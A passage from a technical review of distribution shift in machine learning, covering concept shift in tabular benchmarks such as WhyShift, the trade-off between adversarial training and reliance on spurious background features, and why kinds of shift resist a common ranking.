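All these experiments assume that the core feature has the same relation to the label at test time as in training. This is reasonable for photographs, because people label what they can see. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts this with tabular data, where important variables are often missing. For example, two people with the same job, schooling and working hours can earn different amounts in different places. The relation between inputs and label then differs between those places, even if the model used no spurious cue.

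*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies such changes in five tabular datasets on income, moving house, health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides. Its benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations.

They split each loss of accuracy by means of a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source data $P$ and the target data $Q$:

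$$A_P - A_Q = \underbrace{(A_P - A_{S,P})}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{(A_{S,P} - A_{S,Q})}_{\text{relation to label}} + \underbrace{(A_{S,Q} - A_Q)}_{\text{inputs}}$$

Here $A_P$ and $A_Q$ are the model's accuracies on the source and target datasets, and $A_{S,P}$ and $A_{S,Q}$ are its accuracies on the shared inputs with source and target labels, respectively. The inputs are the same in the middle term, so any loss there must come from the labels.

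| Task | Source → target | Loss (points) | Share from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
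| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

These examples are a selection, and Liu and colleagues constructed the last one to get a shift in the inputs alone. Their broader count covers 169 pairs of places, all with a loss above 8 points, so it provides little evidence about smaller losses. A changed relation between inputs and labels was the main cause in most of these pairs, though the paper gives the share as 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. The accuracy-on-the-line pattern also tended to break down where the relation had changed most.

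The decomposition can compare labels only for inputs that occur in both places, so the percentages in the table describe only the kinds of people or events found in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that existing measures of a changed relation between inputs and labels are ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not overlap fully, and proposes a replacement.

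Methods developed for groups and spurious cues did not help much. JTT, reweighting and subsampling were built on XGBoost, an ordinary decision-tree method, and did about as well as XGBoost alone. Tree-based methods had the highest accuracy in most settings, but their accuracy fell about as much under the shift as that of other methods.

Adding new information helped more. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They suspected language was the reason, since Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so they added a census variable for English proficiency. This reduced the loss between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but did not significantly improve results in South Dakota. Adding labelled data from 250 people in the affected part of the Puerto Rican population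 also helped more than adding data from 250 people chosen at random.

### Training against adversarial perturbations

Protecting a model against one shift can make it more vulnerable to another. An attacker can reduce a network's accuracy to zero with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to images that are too small for people to notice and are chosen to cause errors. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds perturbed images to the training data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that this training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features.

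Their theory concerns linear regression with weights $\theta$ and an attacker who can change the input by at most $\varepsilon$. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2\Big],$$

so large weights are costly because they multiply the attacker's changes. The norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ depends on how the attacker's budget is counted. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (an $\ell_2$ attack), it is the Euclidean length of $\theta$.

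Suppose the core feature and the cue have the same scale and are almost perfectly correlated. A weight vector with 1 on the core feature alone has length 1, while one with ½ on each has length 0.71, so using the cue reduces the attacker's effect by 29%. If the budget instead limits the change to each input number separately (an $\ell_\infty$ attack), the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so using the cue doesn't help. But a cue three times as large needs a weight of only ⅙, which lowers the sum to 0.67 with ½ still on the core feature.

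Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They measured how much each network's accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. The relative loss was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks and 9.7% for an ordinary one. On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

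Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which might explain a worse result on any difficult test. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with added blur and noise, which degrade object and background alike. Accuracy on these fell in proportion to ordinary accuracy. It fell more than proportionally on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet also changes the angle and position of the objects, so backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

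Neuhaus and colleagues' results on Spurious ImageNet fit this pattern. A robust ResNet-50 did much worse there than an ordinary one, though they had relied on the robust network to find the photographs.

### Why the shifts have no general ranking

Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, but Ye and colleagues found no algorithm that beat ERM on both of the shifts they tested. The results may differ because the studies compared different kinds of methods. Pretraining and augmentation did well in the study by Jeon and colleagues, while Ye and colleagues mostly gave every algorithm the same pretrained network and compared ways of training it further.

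The kinds of shift also have no consistent ranking by how much they lower accuracy. Spurious correlation lowered accuracy the most in the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, but in those experiments the correlation was nearly perfect in training or fully reversed at test time. In tabular data, most large drops in accuracy came from a change in the relation between inputs and label, which the design of the image experiments rules out.

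A fair ranking of the kinds of shift would require shifts of equal strength, but researchers have no common unit for measuring strength. For example, leaving out one colour in three and making colour match shape 99% of the time are both strong shifts, but there is no basis for treating them as equally strong. The two *OoD-Bench* measures share a scale from 0 to 1, but Ye and colleagues warn that neither value indicates how hard a dataset is. The accuracy losses in the table below come from different tasks and shift strengths, so they can't be used to rank the kinds of shift.

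| Kind of shift | What changes | Measured loss | What helped | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | How often cue and label occur together | 99.1% to 28.3% (hair colour reversed) | Generated images of missing combinations, pretraining | Strong for near-perfect correlations, weak for mild ones |
| Low-data drift | A value rare in training becomes common | Less than for unseen values in one comparison | Pretraining | Weak; the comparison rests mainly on two datasets |
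| Unseen value (diversity shift) | A value absent from training appears | 97.9% to 87.8% (hair), 93.9% to 37.9% (digits) | Pretraining, augmentation that imitates the change | Strong that harm occurs, but its size varies widely |
| Combined shifts | Several attributes, or both factors of one | 97.0% to 67.7% (hair, milder shift) | Pretraining, augmentation | Moderate; the result depends on the test mix |
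| Changed relation in tables | The label that goes with the same inputs | 8 to 16 points where it caused over 80% of the loss | The missing variable, labelled target data | Moderate; many pairs of places, but few subjects |
| Changed inputs in tables | Which inputs are common | 11.2 points (younger to older) | No method clearly | Weak; one constructed example |
| Adversarial perturbation | Pixels, by amounts chosen to cause errors | Down to 0% accuracy | Adversarial training | Strong for the harm; greater reliance on backgrounds is clearest with $\ell_2$ training |
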